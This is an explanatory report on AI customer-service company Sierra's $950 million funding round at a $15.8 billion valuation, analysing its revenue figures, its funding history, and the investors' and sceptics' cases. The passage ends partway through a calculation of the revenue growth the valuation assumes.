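# Sierra's $950 million funding round at a $15.8 billion valuation

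## The May 2026 funding round and the company behind it

Sierra is a San Francisco company that sells AI agents for customer service. On 4 May 2026 it announced that it was raising $950 million from investors led by Tiger Global, a New York investment firm, and GV, the venture capital fund of Google's parent company Alphabet. The investors valued the company at $15.8 billion, a little over three years after its two founders started it. In November 2026 Sierra announced another round at a $30 billion valuation.

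An AI agent is software built on a language model that converses with a person and acts in other systems, for example by issuing a refund. Older chatbots could recite the refund policy, but an employee had to issue the refund. Large companies spend heavily on people who answer phones and messages, and Sierra's investors are betting that a good part of this spending will go to software. Whether $15.8 billion was a sensible price depends on how fast Sierra's revenue grows, how much of it the company can keep, whether the agents work well enough, and how many competitors can build the same thing.

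### The terms of the deal

Sierra announced the valuation only as "over $15 billion". The $15.8 billion figure comes from CNBC. Quartz, citing CNBC, reported it as a post-money valuation and listed Benchmark, Sequoia and Greenoaks, all venture capital firms that already owned shares in Sierra, among the other participants. Fenwick, the law firm that represented Sierra, confirmed the amount raised and the lead investors but used the company's less exact wording for the valuation.

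A private company usually raises money in rounds, creating new shares and selling them to a group of investors at a negotiated price. The lead investor does most of the negotiating and usually buys a large part of the shares. Rounds are lettered in order, starting with Series A after any early "seed" money. The fund GV called the May round a Series E in *Sierra*, its statement on the investment.

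The valuation follows from the share price. Post-money valuation is the price per share in the round multiplied by all the company's shares, including those just sold. Nobody pays that sum: it extends to the whole company a price that a few investors paid for a small slice. Pre-money valuation is the value before the new money comes in. Orrick's *Pre-Money Valuation*, a law firm's glossary entry, has a simple case: a company worth $8 million takes in $2 million, and the new investor owns 20% of the resulting $10 million. For Sierra, if all the money bought new shares, the same steps give:

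- Pre-money valuation: $15.8 billion − $0.95 billion = $14.85 billion
- Share sold to the investors: $0.95 billion ÷ $15.8 billion = about 6.0%

Companies of this size sometimes let founders and employees sell some of their own shares in a funding round, and Sierra has not said whether anyone did so in this one. If $200 million of the $950 million had gone to such sellers at the same price, the investors would still own 6.0%, but Sierra would have received only $750 million and its pre-money valuation would have been $15.05 billion.

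It also did not publish the price per share, how the investors divided the $950 million, whether any of them gained a board seat, or what rights came with the shares. The rights probably matter most for interpreting the $15.8 billion valuation. Investors in a round like this normally buy preferred stock, and Carta's *Pre-money vs. post-money valuations* lists liquidation preferences among the factors that interact with a valuation. A liquidation preference entitles its holder to payment before ordinary shareholders when someone buys the company. In a common version, the holder receives the larger of its original investment and its percentage of the sale price.

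If the May investors have that version and no other class of shares ranks ahead of theirs, they would take their $950 million back in a $5 billion sale of Sierra, because a 6.0% share of the price would bring them only about $300 million. The other shareholders would divide the rest. An ordinary share held by an employee lacks this protection, so it is worth less. The post-money formula applies the same price to both kinds of share, so it tends to overstate what the whole company is worth, though outsiders cannot tell by how much in Sierra's case.

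Investors most often compare the valuation with annual recurring revenue (ARR), which is current revenue from continuing contracts expressed as a yearly rate. SiliconANGLE's *AI agent startup Sierra valued at $15B in new $950M funding round* (2026) gives Sierra's own figure of $150 million, or $12.5 million a month. A company that reached that rate only recently has taken in much less than $150 million over the past year. ARR also leaves out spending on staff and computing, so it does not measure profit.

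### The founders

Bret Taylor, the chief executive, and Clay Bavor met at Google. Contrary Research traces both careers. Taylor studied computer science at Stanford and began as an engineer at Google, where he helped create Google Maps. He left in 2007 to found FriendFeed, a social network, and became Facebook's chief technology officer after Facebook bought it. His next company, Quip, made software for writing and editing documents. Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer relationships, bought Quip for $750 million in 2016, and Taylor rose to become co-chief executive of Salesforce alongside Marc Benioff. He also chaired Twitter's board while Elon Musk was negotiating to buy the company.

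Taylor has chaired the board of OpenAI, one of the companies whose language models Sierra uses, since November 2023. When Sierra launched, he promised to step aside from decisions where the two companies might overlap (Robison, 2024, *OpenAI Chair Bret Taylor says he’ll recuse himself*).

Bavor spent 18 years at Google. He led design and product development for Gmail, Docs and Drive, and later ran the company's virtual reality work and Google Labs, its unit for experimental products. *Revolutionizing Customer Experience*, a post by Sierra investor ICONIQ, also credits him with leading Google Lens, which identifies objects in pictures.

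According to Contrary Research, the company began without a product. In 2022 Reid Hoffman, the founder of LinkedIn, showed Taylor an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4, and over lunch soon afterwards Taylor and Bavor agreed to start a company together. Taylor announced his departure from Salesforce on 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT. The two then spent part of 2023 asking executives in various industries where language models could be useful immediately. They chose customer service because of its cost. Taylor estimated that a call to a contact centre costs $10 to $20, often more than the company earns from the customer who is calling, and thought language models could cut this by a factor of 100, to 10 to 20 cents.

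Sierra launched publicly on 13 February 2024, which may be why some reports give 2024 as its founding year. It had 30 employees at the time. According to Fortune (2024), its agents were already handling hundreds of thousands of conversations a month for clients including WeightWatchers, the radio company SiriusXM, the speaker maker Sonos and the footwear brand OluKai.

### What Sierra sells, and to whom

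Sierra's main product is Agent OS, a platform on which a company builds its own agent and gives it a name, a tone of voice and a set of rules. Engineers can write the agent's behaviour in code with Agent SDK, and staff who do not program can describe it in ordinary language in Agent Studio. Ghostwriter, added in March 2026, drafts agents from plain-English instructions and records of past conversations. Sierra also sells Live Assist, which suggests replies and next steps to human employees during a call. The platform uses more than 15 open-source and proprietary models, according to SiliconANGLE, rather than relying on a language model of Sierra's own. Quartz named OpenAI and Anthropic as suppliers. For much of this work Sierra charges by result, such as a resolved problem, whereas older software firms charge per user.

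SiliconANGLE's example of a task for such an agent is moving a customer to a different subscription tier. Take a subscriber to a music service who phones to switch to a cheaper plan. On an older phone system the caller picks an option from a menu, waits, and explains the matter to an employee, who makes the change in the billing software. Contrary Research's description of the product suggests how the call would run with a Sierra agent:

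1. The agent answers, greets the caller and asks what the call is about. A language model classifies the reply as a request to change plans.
2. The agent checks the caller's identity and retrieves the account from the billing system, together with the company's rules on plan changes. One rule might be that a cheaper plan starts on the next billing date. The company may also have set the agent to offer a discount first, to keep the customer on the current plan.
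3. The caller turns the discount down and accepts the new price. The agent sends the billing system an instruction to change the plan.
4. The agent confirms the change and the date, and the call ends without an employee having taken part.

Other models, which Sierra calls supervisors, check the agent's output during the call, and the platform records which documents and systems the agent used. If the caller raises an issue outside the agent's scope, such as a disputed charge that no rule covers, the agent collects the details, writes a summary and transfers the call to an employee.

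The third step has most of the commercial value and most of the risk. A wrong instruction to a billing system changes what somebody pays, which is more serious than the nuisance of a wrong answer about a plan.

Sierra sells mostly to very large companies that serve consumers. In its May announcement, it claimed to serve over 40% of the Fortune 50, the fifty largest American companies by revenue, or at least 21 companies. It did not say how much of each company's customer service its agents handle, and a trial in one division would presumably count. Quartz named the insurers Prudential, Cigna and Blue Cross Blue Shield and the lender Rocket Mortgage as clients. The customer mix seems to have shifted towards bigger companies. In September 2025, Sierra said over 20% of its customers had more than $10 billion in yearly revenue, and by the following May GV put the share at more than 30%.

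Sierra said that two years earlier, most of its customers' agents were limited to support, such as tracking orders and resetting passwords. By May 2026 it listed insurance claims, mortgage refinancing and sales among their tasks. Sierra reported that the department store Nordstrom launched a telephone agent in five weeks. It said Singtel, a telecommunications company in Singapore, took ten weeks and reached a resolution rate (the share of conversations the agent settles without passing them to a person) of over 70%. Sierra chose which customers to mention, and it did not explain how Singtel counts a resolved conversation. Its claim of "billions of customer interactions" is even harder to interpret, because an interaction could be a whole call or a single message. Contrary Research expected hundreds of millions of conversations for 2025.

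### The funding rounds from 2024 to November 2026

The earliest valuation is the least certain. In January 2024, Bloomberg Law's *Bret Taylor’s AI Firm to Get Funds at Near-$1 Billion Value* (2024) cited an unnamed person who expected Sequoia to lead an $85 million investment at almost $1 billion. Sierra and Sequoia declined to comment, and Contrary Research notes that nobody officially confirmed the valuation. When Sierra launched a few weeks later, Fortune reported that investors led by Sequoia and Benchmark had put in $110 million in total. That total probably includes the $85 million and an earlier round of about $25 million, which would fit with ICONIQ calling the next round, in October 2024, a Series C.

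The later rounds are better documented. Reuters' *OpenAI chair's AI startup Sierra gets $4.5 billion valuation in latest funding* (2024) attributes the October 2024 terms to the company, and NBC Los Angeles' *Bret Taylor's AI startup Sierra raises funding at $4.5 billion valuation* gives the same numbers. Taylor conceded at the time that AI funding looked "frothy", though he thought hindsight would probably justify it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Bret Taylor’s AI Startup Sierra Valued at $4.5 Billion* (2024). Sierra's own post covers the September 2025 round, and SiliconANGLE's *AI agent startup Sierra raises $350M in funding at $10B valuation* (2025) gives the date the company confirmed it. Sierra's *Series F (Building the digital front door)* (2026) gives the terms of the November 2026 round. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sierra raises $1.75B at a $30B valuation for AI customer service agents*,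 described the new valuation as almost double that of May.

| Date | Amount | Lead investors | Valuation | Basis for the valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–February 2024 | $110 million in total by the launch | Sequoia, Benchmark | about $1 billion | Press report, never confirmed |
| 28 October 2024 | $175 million | Greenoaks | $4.5 billion | Company statement |
| 4 September 2025 | $350 million | Greenoaks | $10 billion | Company statement |
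| 4 May 2026 | $950 million | Tiger Global, GV | $15.8 billion (post-money) | CNBC; the company gave "over $15 billion" |
| 23 November 2026 | $1.75 billion | Greenoaks, Lightspeed | $30 billion | Company statement |

The table omits one investment, by Vision Fund 2, a large technology fund run by Japan's SoftBank Group. Sierra's founders announced it in December 2025 as the company expanded to Japan. Axios' *Sierra secures Softbank investment and Japan expansion* (2025) gives neither an amount nor a valuation.

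The valuations are also not strictly comparable, since Sierra did not specify whether the $10 billion and the $30 billion include the new money. The rise from $10 billion to $15.8 billion is 58%, but $950 million of that is cash that investors paid in. If the $10 billion was a post-money figure and all the May money bought new shares, it is fairer to compare $10 billion with the pre-money $14.85 billion, a rise of 48.5% in eight months. Even that is an upper limit on the gain for someone who held shares throughout, because any shares that Sierra issued in between, to SoftBank or to employees, diluted existing holdings.

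### What the money is for

Sierra wrote in its May announcement that it "now has more than $1 billion to invest". Many readers misunderstood this sentence. In a news item two days later, Chowdhry (2026), in *Sierra*, presented "more than $1 billion" as the total the company had ever raised. The total was much higher. Contrary Research had counted $635 million by November 2025, the sum of the first three rows of the table, and the May round brought this to $1.585 billion, excluding any money from SoftBank. *Sierra*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra, likewise gives $1.58 billion raised and lists over $1 billion of cash on hand separately.

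The gap between the two numbers gives some indication of how much Sierra had already spent. If its cash stood only just above $1 billion after the round, the company had spent a little under $585 million of its investors' money since 2023, plus whatever SoftBank had put in. If "more than $1 billion" meant $1.4 billion, it had spent far less. Sierra publishes no accounts that would show the actual figure.

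Sierra described its plans for the money only in general terms, saying it wanted to become "the global standard" for companies that use AI to change how they deal with customers. Its post about the September 2025 round had been more specific, with plans for the platform, for growth in the United States and for larger operations in Europe and Asia. SiliconANGLE speculated that Sierra might replace some of the models it buys with its own to lower running costs, but the company had not announced such a plan. Explaining the round to CNBC, Taylor said, "There's just a lot of competition," and added that Sierra, which he described as several times the size of its nearest rival, meant to spend aggressively to extend its lead.

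He also told CNBC that an initial public offering, a company's first sale of shares on a stock exchange, was "definitely in our future", though Sierra would stay private for now. A listing would require Sierra to publish audited revenue and losses, and anyone could trade its shares based on those figures. Until then, a handful of investors, who can see figures that outsiders cannot, set the share price at each round. They did so again in November, when the lead investors of every earlier round put in more money.

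## The case for the valuation and the case against it

Some investors who bought Sierra's shares in May have published their reasons for paying the price. They presumably studied the company's accounts first, which the sceptics could not do. The best-known sceptics have warned about AI companies in general, so much of the case against Sierra's valuation is a general argument applied to one company.

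### The investors' case

GV gave the fullest explanation, arguing that every business has to deal with customers, so a company that makes good software for doing so can sell to almost any industry. As evidence that Sierra was already doing this, GV cited its customers in 15 countries and the high share of very large companies among them. GV added that Sierra's ARR had passed $100 million in seven quarters, and called the company's figures "historic".

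A big customer can be worth far more than its first contract. A company that receives tens of millions of calls a year can start by giving Sierra one kind of call and add others later, which increases Sierra's revenue without new clients. Such companies are also hard for a newcomer to win, because a bank or an insurer will normally put a supplier through security and legal reviews before giving its software access to customer accounts. GV thought the founders, Taylor and Bavor, had the credibility to win approval from large organisations. Taylor had helped run Salesforce, which sells to the same companies.

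Some outside evidence supports this. The Information, a technology news site, cited a consultant to Salesforce's customers who said Sierra had signed some of them. Taylor's old job at Salesforce probably helped him get meetings with companies like these. It will help him less when contracts come up for renewal, because customers will know by then how well the agent works.

Peter Fenton, a partner at Benchmark, based his case on Sierra's rapid growth. The company had reached $150 million in ARR in eight quarters, which Fenton called "ridiculous", and he described it as the winner in its category "by all measures", according to Quartz. As a reason to expect more growth, he said industries that used to adopt technology slowly were now hurrying because they feared falling behind. He said "a watchful, waiting approach in AI is a path to extinction".

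If large companies pick a supplier in the next few years and then keep it, an early lead is worth much more than current revenue. Fenton's praise is weak evidence that this will happen. He is a friend of Taylor's, the two discussed what Taylor might do after Salesforce, and Benchmark has owned Sierra shares since before the launch. Benchmark's purchase of more shares in May is better evidence, although neither company has said how much Benchmark spent.

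Taylor's claim that Sierra is "multiples larger" than its nearest rival is hard to assess. In the remarks Quartz reported, he did not name the rival or say whether he meant revenue, customers or conversations. The comparison could also change greatly depending on whether he counted only startups that sell nothing but service agents or also included older software companies with their own agents.

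The investors also expect agents to do more than customer support. GV mentioned mortgage origination and customer retention. In *Sierra CEO Bret Taylor*, a September 2025 interview on The Verge's podcast Decoder, Taylor gave Heath examples of agents that act without a person's help. A homeowner could refinance a mortgage from start to finish with an agent built on Sierra's platform. A shopper could send a retailer a photo of damaged goods, and the agent would decide the warranty claim and ship a replacement.

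Work of this kind matters to the valuation because customers may pay more for it. Resetting a password saves a company the cost of a phone call, while persuading a subscriber to stay may bring in years of revenue. Taylor talked about cutting churn, the share of customers who leave in a given period, by five percentage points. If yearly churn fell from 20% to 15%, the average customer would stay for 6.7 years (1 ÷ 0.15) instead of 5 (1 ÷ 0.20) and bring in a third more revenue. A company would pay well for this if it could be sure that the agent was the cause, which is difficult when prices and competitors' offers change at the same time.

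By November 2026, the results Sierra charged for included originating a loan, paying an insurance claim and keeping a subscriber. Sierra did not disclose what share of its revenue came from such work, so outsiders cannot tell whether its business beyond customer support is already large or still limited to a few prominent examples.

These are reasons to think Sierra is valuable, but an investor could accept all of them and conclude that the company was worth $8 billion or $30 billion. GV did not publish the calculation it used to reach $15.8 billion.

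### What the Fortune 50 figure measures

The claim about the Fortune 50 is prominent in the investors' case, but its wording has varied. In May, GV put the figure at 40%, Taylor said more than 40%, and SiliconANGLE reported Sierra's claim as "nearly half". In November, according to Stanciuc, Sierra claimed almost half. More than 40% but less than half of 50 companies is 21 to 24, so Sierra gained at most three of these companies, net, between May and November, unless the yearly revision of the list changed the count.

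Sierra's ARR, meanwhile, grew from the $150 million it announced in February to more than $400 million in October. Most of that growth almost certainly came from companies outside the Fortune 50 or from existing customers that used Sierra more, so the number of famous customers is a poor guide to revenue.

One reason is that "customer" covers contracts of very different sizes. Guardian, an American insurer outside the Fortune 50, has disclosed that it will use Sierra's agents for about a million calls a year on dental benefits, along with payments and claim checks, as Dina reported in *Guardian hands 1 million dental calls a year to Sierra's AI agents* (2026). At Taylor's estimate of $10 to $20 per contact-centre call, having people answer a million calls would cost $10 million to $20 million a year.

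Sierra's fee is not public. If it charged $1.50 per resolved call and its agent resolved 70% of the dental calls, those calls would bring in $1.05 million a year. A Fortune 50 company might pay many times that amount if it handed over all its calls, or a small fraction of it if it were still running a trial in a single division.

The average contract was probably modest at the time of the May round. In September 2025, Taylor confirmed to Heath that Sierra had hundreds of customers, half of them with more than $1 billion in yearly revenue. Even if "hundreds" meant only 200 and Sierra had added none by the following spring, an ARR of $150 million would average $750,000 per customer, and more customers would lower that average. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, $750,000 is 0.0075% of the total. This could mean that Sierra had a lot of room to expand its contracts, or that many large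 companies were still experimenting.

At least 21 of the largest companies in the United States have looked at Sierra and chosen to use it, and their names make the next sale easier. But this count doesn't show whether those companies also use a competitor's agents, or how many earlier customers have left.

### The sceptics' case

Warnings about AI valuations were common well before the May round. Rogelberg (2025) collected several in *OpenAI board chair doubles down on CEO Sam Altman’s belief*. Torsten Sløk, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo Global Management, warned in July 2025 that the ten largest companies in the S&P 500 were more overvalued than the top ten had been in the dot-com era. Joseph Tsai, the chair of Alibaba, and Tom Siebel of the software company C3.ai also warned of a bubble. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told Big Technology that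 parts of the AI industry were probably in a bubble.

These comments were about the AI market, not Sierra. Sløk's is the hardest to apply to Sierra because he was describing publicly traded companies, which publish audited accounts. Those companies could be overpriced while a small private company was not, or the other way round. There is also contrary evidence about the market. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, pointed out that rental prices for its chips were rising, even for models two generations old. That suggests real demand for computing, but computing is an expense for Sierra, which pays for it through the AI models it uses.

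The sceptics' argument about Sierra starts with the price, which was about 105 times the company's latest announced ARR. At such a multiple, investors can lose money even if the company grows every year, because later buyers may pay less for each dollar of revenue. Sierra also does not publish its gross margin, so outsiders do not know how much revenue is left after the direct cost of providing the service. Taylor told Heath that an agent may need more than 20 separate language model requests to produce one reply, and that Sierra gives customers a lot of help building their agents, both of which add to its costs.

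Sierra pays OpenAI and Anthropic for models, and either company could sell customer service agents itself without having to pay another company for the models. In their November announcement, Sierra's founders cited Anthropic's record stock market listing as a sign of how fast AI was moving. The listing also gave Anthropic a great deal of money to spend on new products.

Sequoia, which owns Sierra shares, has considered this danger. Its *AI Ascent 2026* (2026), a summary of its April conference, includes advice from its partner Pat Grady to founders who build on the AI labs' models. He told them to "build moats from the customer back" (a moat is an advantage that competitors cannot easily copy) and to exploit the gap between what the models can do and what the Fortune 500 has put to use. Sierra fits this description well, but the gap may close if large companies learn to use the models directly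 or many other sellers rush in to fill it.

Taylor's account of his own product suggests how fast that could happen. He told Heath that answering questions from a company's documents was already close to a commodity, and that most engineers could build such a system in a weekend. Customers came to Sierra for harder problems, such as keeping an agent within the rules of a regulated business or stopping it from mistaking a car horn for an interruption. He expected the noise problem, at least, to be easy in three or four years, and said Sierra had so much demand because it was still hard. Investors who expect to hold their shares longer than that are relying on Sierra to find new problems that others cannot solve.

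His reply to the threat is that companies would rather buy a solution than write software they would then have to maintain. He compared software to a lawn that somebody must tend. This is a reasonable answer to the worry that customers will build their own agents, but it doesn't address competition from other sellers, who would also offer to maintain the software.

Adoption might also stall. Heath cited an MIT report about companies that spent heavily on AI without seeing results, and asked whether the bubble might be in selling AI to businesses, as Sierra does. Taylor admitted that he worried about this but rejected the report, though he said he did not know what its data was based on. He thought the report wrongly grouped together companies that built their own AI tools and companies that bought finished products. He called many in-house projects "AI tourism" and said that "basically a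 100 percent" of the customers that tried Sierra in a limited trial had gone on to use it with the public.

Taylor's distinction between building and buying is fair, but the success rate is the seller's own figure and measures only an early step. A customer can start with one kind of call and never add a second. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has also linked the future of the boom to what large companies do next. *Satya Nadella’s biggest AI bubble warning yet* (Angelo, 2026) presented his remarks at Davos as a challenge to the Fortune 500 to reinvent office work. Fenton's description of the market also implies a risk, because companies that buy for fear of being left behind may cut back if the fear passes before the benefits arrive.

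Most of the favourable numbers come from Sierra or its shareholders. A TechCrunch article reposted by Appetizer Mobile described Sierra as "very proactive in touting its own growth", with announcements of $100 million in ARR in late November and $150 million in early February. This is a reason for caution more than disbelief. Investors who put in $950 million could ask to see the contracts, and Sierra would risk lawsuits if it misled them. But Sierra can choose which true figures to publish, and it has announced its ARR at several round numbers but not its spending.

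The $150 million ARR figure was already three months old at the time of the May round, so the real multiple was probably somewhat lower than 105. The ARR above $400 million that Sierra reported for October further weakens the objection to the price, but it doesn't address the questions about margins and suppliers. The $30 billion valuation is more ambiguous evidence. Greenoaks already held Sierra shares and so had a reason to welcome a higher price, but its co-leader, Lightspeed, had never led a Sierra round and had less to gain from making the earlier investors look good.

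### Taylor's view of the bubble

Taylor agrees with much of the sceptics' case. In the Decoder interview, which took place the week Sierra announced its $10 billion valuation, Heath repeated OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's remark that someone would lose "a phenomenal amount of money" on AI, and asked whether Taylor agreed. "Oh, absolutely, yes," he replied. He expected AI to transform the economy as the internet had, and also thought it was in a bubble in which "a lot of people will lose a lot of money".

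Taylor saw no contradiction, because both things had been true of the internet in the 1990s. The pet-supplies retailer Pets.com and the grocery-delivery company Webvan failed, while Amazon and Google, from the same period, became two of the largest companies in the world. Taylor had watched the boom as a student at Stanford, and he returned to the comparison that October in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Chairman Says a Dot-Com-Like Bust Wouldn’t Be All Bad* (2025).

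On 22 January 2026, Bret Taylor told CNBC at Davos that AI was "probably" a bubble, with both "smart money" and "dumb money" funding competitors at every level of the industry (Longterm Wiki, *OpenAI chair Bret Taylor says AI is 'probably' a bubble*). He explained that money becomes plentiful once everyone knows how much AI will matter (OODA Loop, *OpenAI chair Bret Taylor says AI is ‘probably’ a bubble*). He expected a correction and consolidation "over the next few years".

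The January wording is a safer guide to the timing than Quartz's account of what he said in May. Quartz reported that he predicted a correction before the middle of the decade, which had already passed. It also reported that he expected a "culling effect", after which investment would concentrate in a few dominant companies.

Taylor and Bavor sounded more confident in November. They acknowledged the fear that investment in AI would not earn an adequate return, but wrote that "our experience tells a different story". As evidence, they cited old and heavily regulated companies that were adopting AI quickly, and listed sixteen customers with origins dating from 1784 (the bank BNY) to 1898 (Cox Automotive). The list is good evidence that Sierra can sell to cautious buyers, but a company with excellent customers can still be a bad investment at a given price. Taylor may have changed his mind since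 January, or he may have been writing in the usual tone of a funding announcement.

His earlier position is consistent with raising money at $15.8 billion. Someone who believes investors are overpaying for AI companies has a good reason to sell shares in one. A company with more than $1 billion in cash is also more likely to survive a correction than one that has to raise money during it.

It is harder to see why a buyer who shared Taylor's view would pay the price, but a simple example shows how it could make sense. Suppose that investors value ten AI companies at $10 billion each. One of the ten will end up worth $80 billion and the rest will be worth nothing. The group is overpriced, since investors value it at $100 billion and it will be worth $80 billion. The value of each company depends on its chance of being the survivor:

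- With a 10% chance, it is worth 0.10 × $80 billion = $8 billion, less than its price.
- With a 12.5% chance, it is worth exactly $10 billion.
- With a 20% chance, it is worth $16 billion, well above its price.

A buyer can therefore believe there is a bubble and still think Sierra is cheap, provided its chances are clearly better than average. But the ten companies' chances must add up to 100%, so their backers cannot all be right that their own company's chances are better than average. Axios' *AI+* (2026), published on the day of Taylor's CNBC interview, reported the same attitude at Davos, where the bubble was "always someone else's problem". Taylor is a partial exception, since he had told Heath that he worried about his own business.

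The dot-com comparison is also more comforting for the public than for shareholders. Taylor observed that many of the companies that laid fibre-optic cable went bankrupt, and that the next owners put the cable to use. This benefited internet users but was little help to the people who had paid for the cable. Rogelberg gives the example of Global Crossing, which was once worth $55 billion and went bankrupt in 2002.

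The May investors could be right that Sierra will outlast its competitors and still have paid too much for it. Rogelberg notes that Amazon's shares have risen by nearly 15,000% since October 2000, but they had already fallen a long way by then. Someone who bought near the peak in December 1999 had to wait about ten years to break even.

### Five questions that divide the two sides

Optimists and sceptics can agree that agents do useful work and that many AI companies will fail. Their disagreement about Sierra's price comes down to five questions:

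1. Can Sierra's revenue grow fast enough, and for long enough, to catch up with a price set so far ahead of it?
2. Will customers stay and expand after their first contracts, and how much of what they pay will remain once Sierra has covered its models, phone lines and staff?
3. Are the agents reliable enough for companies to trust them with loans and insurance claims as well as password resets?
4. Can Sierra keep its lead over other startups, established software companies and its own model suppliers?
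5. How much of the roughly $400 billion a year that Taylor says the world spends on customer service can move to software, and how much of that would software sellers receive after customers have taken their savings?

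## How much revenue the valuation assumes

The investors who bought shares in May 2026 paid mostly for revenue that Sierra did not yet have. A simple calculation can roughly estimate the growth they were counting on, but it depends on Sierra's revenue at the time, for which published figures range from $150 million to $200 million.

### Sierra's ARR from 2024 to October 2026

Three of the figures come from the company. Sierra reported ARR of $100 million in November 2025. Taylor and Bavor announced more than $150 million on 6 February in *Year two in review* (2026). In October Sierra disclosed that it had passed $400 million, according to International Business Times' *Salesforce Ex-CEO's AI Startup Sierra Hits $30 Billion Valuation* (2026).

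In *Sierra's revenue flex*, a November 2025 interview with Sources, Taylor said ARR had been about $20 million a year earlier. The other figures are from Sacra, including the $200 million for May, which Sierra does not seem to have announced.

| Date | ARR | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | about $20 million | Taylor, a year later |
| End of 2024 | $26 million | Sacra |
| November 2025 | $100 million | Sierra |
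| End of 2025 | $130 million | Sacra |
| Early February 2026 | over $150 million | Sierra |
| May 2026 | $200 million | Sacra |
| October 2026 | over $400 million | Sierra |

ARR quadrupled in the eleven months to October 2026, but it grew unevenly. Yang Liang (2026), in a report for the Chinese technology site DoNews, wrote that Sierra added more than $150 million in the third quarter, which would put ARR at roughly $250 million at the start of that quarter. On these numbers, Sierra added about $50 million a quarter from November until the summer, then three times as much in the third quarter.

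A few very large contracts could explain a jump like that. In February, Sierra had already credited its faster growth to "significant adoption across the Fortune 20". It has not published the share of ARR that comes from its biggest customers, so outsiders cannot tell how much revenue it would lose if one of them left.

In May, SiliconANGLE and the trade site CMSWire still used the February figure, presumably because Sierra had announced nothing newer. Newcomer's *13 Videos From the Cerebral Valley Voice Summit* reported that Sierra had more than $165 million "in revenue". The newsletter covered a conference where Taylor spoke two days after the funding announcement.

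That cannot have been revenue over the previous year. Sierra earned less than $50 million in the six months before November 2025, when ARR was below $100 million. It earned at most $37.5 million in the next three months, when ARR was no more than $150 million, and at most $50 million in the three months before the deal, when ARR was no more than $200 million. The total is less than $138 million, excluding any one-off fees.

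Newcomer's figure was probably a more recent ARR mislabeled as revenue. *Bret Taylor's Agentforce Competitor Sierra Hits $100M In Revenue* (Morgan, 2025) mixes up the terms in the same way, using "revenue" in the headline and ARR in the text. If Newcomer's figure was ARR, Sierra's ARR on the day of the deal was most likely between $165 million and $200 million.

### How firm the ARR figures are

Taylor argued to Sources that Sierra calculates ARR more strictly than most companies. Sierra signs customers for at least twelve months, and often for several years. It bills each year in advance and gives customers 30 days to pay. Many AI startups have no such contracts and calculate ARR by multiplying one good month's revenue by twelve.

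A startup without contracts might take in $10 million in its best month and announce an ARR of $120 million. If a third of its users leave the following month, its revenue falls to a yearly rate of $80 million, and it never collects the $120 million. Sierra's customers cannot leave so quickly, so its ARR is more dependable over the next year. However, ARR suits fees that depend on outcomes less well than fixed subscriptions.

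Since Sierra's annual recurring revenue (ARR) was $100 million in November 2025, at least $300 million of the $400 million in October 2026 came from contracts that customers had signed or enlarged within the previous eleven months. If every contract runs for at least twelve months, almost none of that $300 million had yet come up for renewal. Three quarters of Sierra's ARR is therefore evidence that large companies were willing to try its agents for a year, but not yet that they will renew.

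Sierra also had reasons to publicise the number. Taylor told Sources he wanted job candidates and potential customers to know Sierra was ahead of its competitors, and added that there was "no official leaderboard". Auditors do not normally check ARR before a private company announces it, and investors are sometimes surprised. AI stocks fell in October 2026 after a report that OpenAI's annualised revenue was far below what people had believed (Wheatley, 2026, *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*).

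### The price of each dollar of revenue

A revenue multiple is a valuation divided by ARR or yearly revenue. The multiple of 105 for the May round uses the February ARR. With Newcomer's figure of $165 million it would be 96, and with Sacra's $200 million it would be 79.

Sacra also divides the May valuation by the October ARR and gets about 40. This multiple is useful for judging the purchase in hindsight, but nobody could have bought at it, because by the time Sierra had $400 million in ARR, its investors were discussing a much higher price. Asplund's *Sierra vs Decagon* has a milder form of the same problem. It gives a multiple of 100 for the September 2025 round by dividing the $10 billion valuation by an ARR that Sierra reached only after the round, so the buyers paid more than 100 times ARR.

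Comparing these multiples with those of other companies gives some idea of whether they are unusual. The table uses Sacra's figures for four sellers of customer service software. The figures for Samsara, a publicly traded company that sells software to operators of vehicle fleets, come from 24/7 Wall St.'s *Samsara hits $2.3B ARR with record million-dollar customer additions* (2026).

| Company | Valuation | ARR or annualised revenue | Multiple |
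|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra | $15.8 billion, May 2026 | $150 million, February 2026 | 105 |
| Sierra | $15.8 billion, May 2026 | $200 million, May 2026 | 79 |
| Sierra | $30 billion, November 2026 | $400 million, October 2026 | 75 |
| Wonderful | $5 billion, September 2026 | $70 million, August 2026 | 71 |
| Parloa | $3 billion, January 2026 | $52 million, 2025 | 58 |
| Decagon | $4.5 billion, latest round | $100 million, August 2026 | 45 |
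| Fin | $3.6 billion, sale to Salesforce | about $400 million, September 2026 | 9 |
| Samsara | $15.9 billion, December 2026 | $2.3 billion, December 2026 | 7 |

Sierra was expensive even among AI startups, though the difference is smaller than it appears from the table. Decagon's multiple is low partly because its revenue has grown since its last round. The same valuation is 102 times its revenue at the end of 2025, which was $44 million. Sierra was also growing faster than some of the others. Its ARR rose by 400% in 2025, by Sacra's estimate, while Parloa's rose by 117%.

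But a comparison with other startups cannot show whether all of them are overpriced, because private investors set those prices too, during the same boom and sometimes with the same hopes. Samsara is a more independent comparison because anyone can buy or sell its shares. In December, the stock market valued Samsara at almost exactly the same amount as private investors had valued Sierra in May, but Samsara had about fifteen times Sierra's February ARR. Samsara is only one listed company and may not be typical of the software industry, although Fin's multiple was similar.

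The gap mostly reflects expected growth. Fin had about as much ARR as Sierra in the autumn of 2026, but it was growing by 27% a year. If Sierra's valuation stayed at $15.8 billion, its ARR would have to double four times, from $150 million to $2.4 billion, for its multiple to fall from 105 to just under 7, which is Samsara's level. The May investors would have made nothing by then, so they need considerably more growth than this.

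### Working backwards from $15.8 billion

To see how much more, suppose that an investor wants to earn 25% a year and expects to sell after five years, in May 2031, when buyers will pay ten times revenue for a company like Sierra. All three assumptions are open to argument, but they make the calculation short:

1. Earning 25% a year for five years means multiplying the money by 1.25⁵, or about 3.05. Sierra would have to be worth $15.8 billion × 3.05 = $48.2 billion.
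2. At ten times revenue, that takes $48.2 billion ÷ 10 = $4.8 billion in yearly revenue.
3. This is 32 times $150 million. Since 32 is 2⁵, revenue would have to double every year for five years: to $300 million, $600 million, $1.2 billion, $2.4 billion and $4.8 billion.

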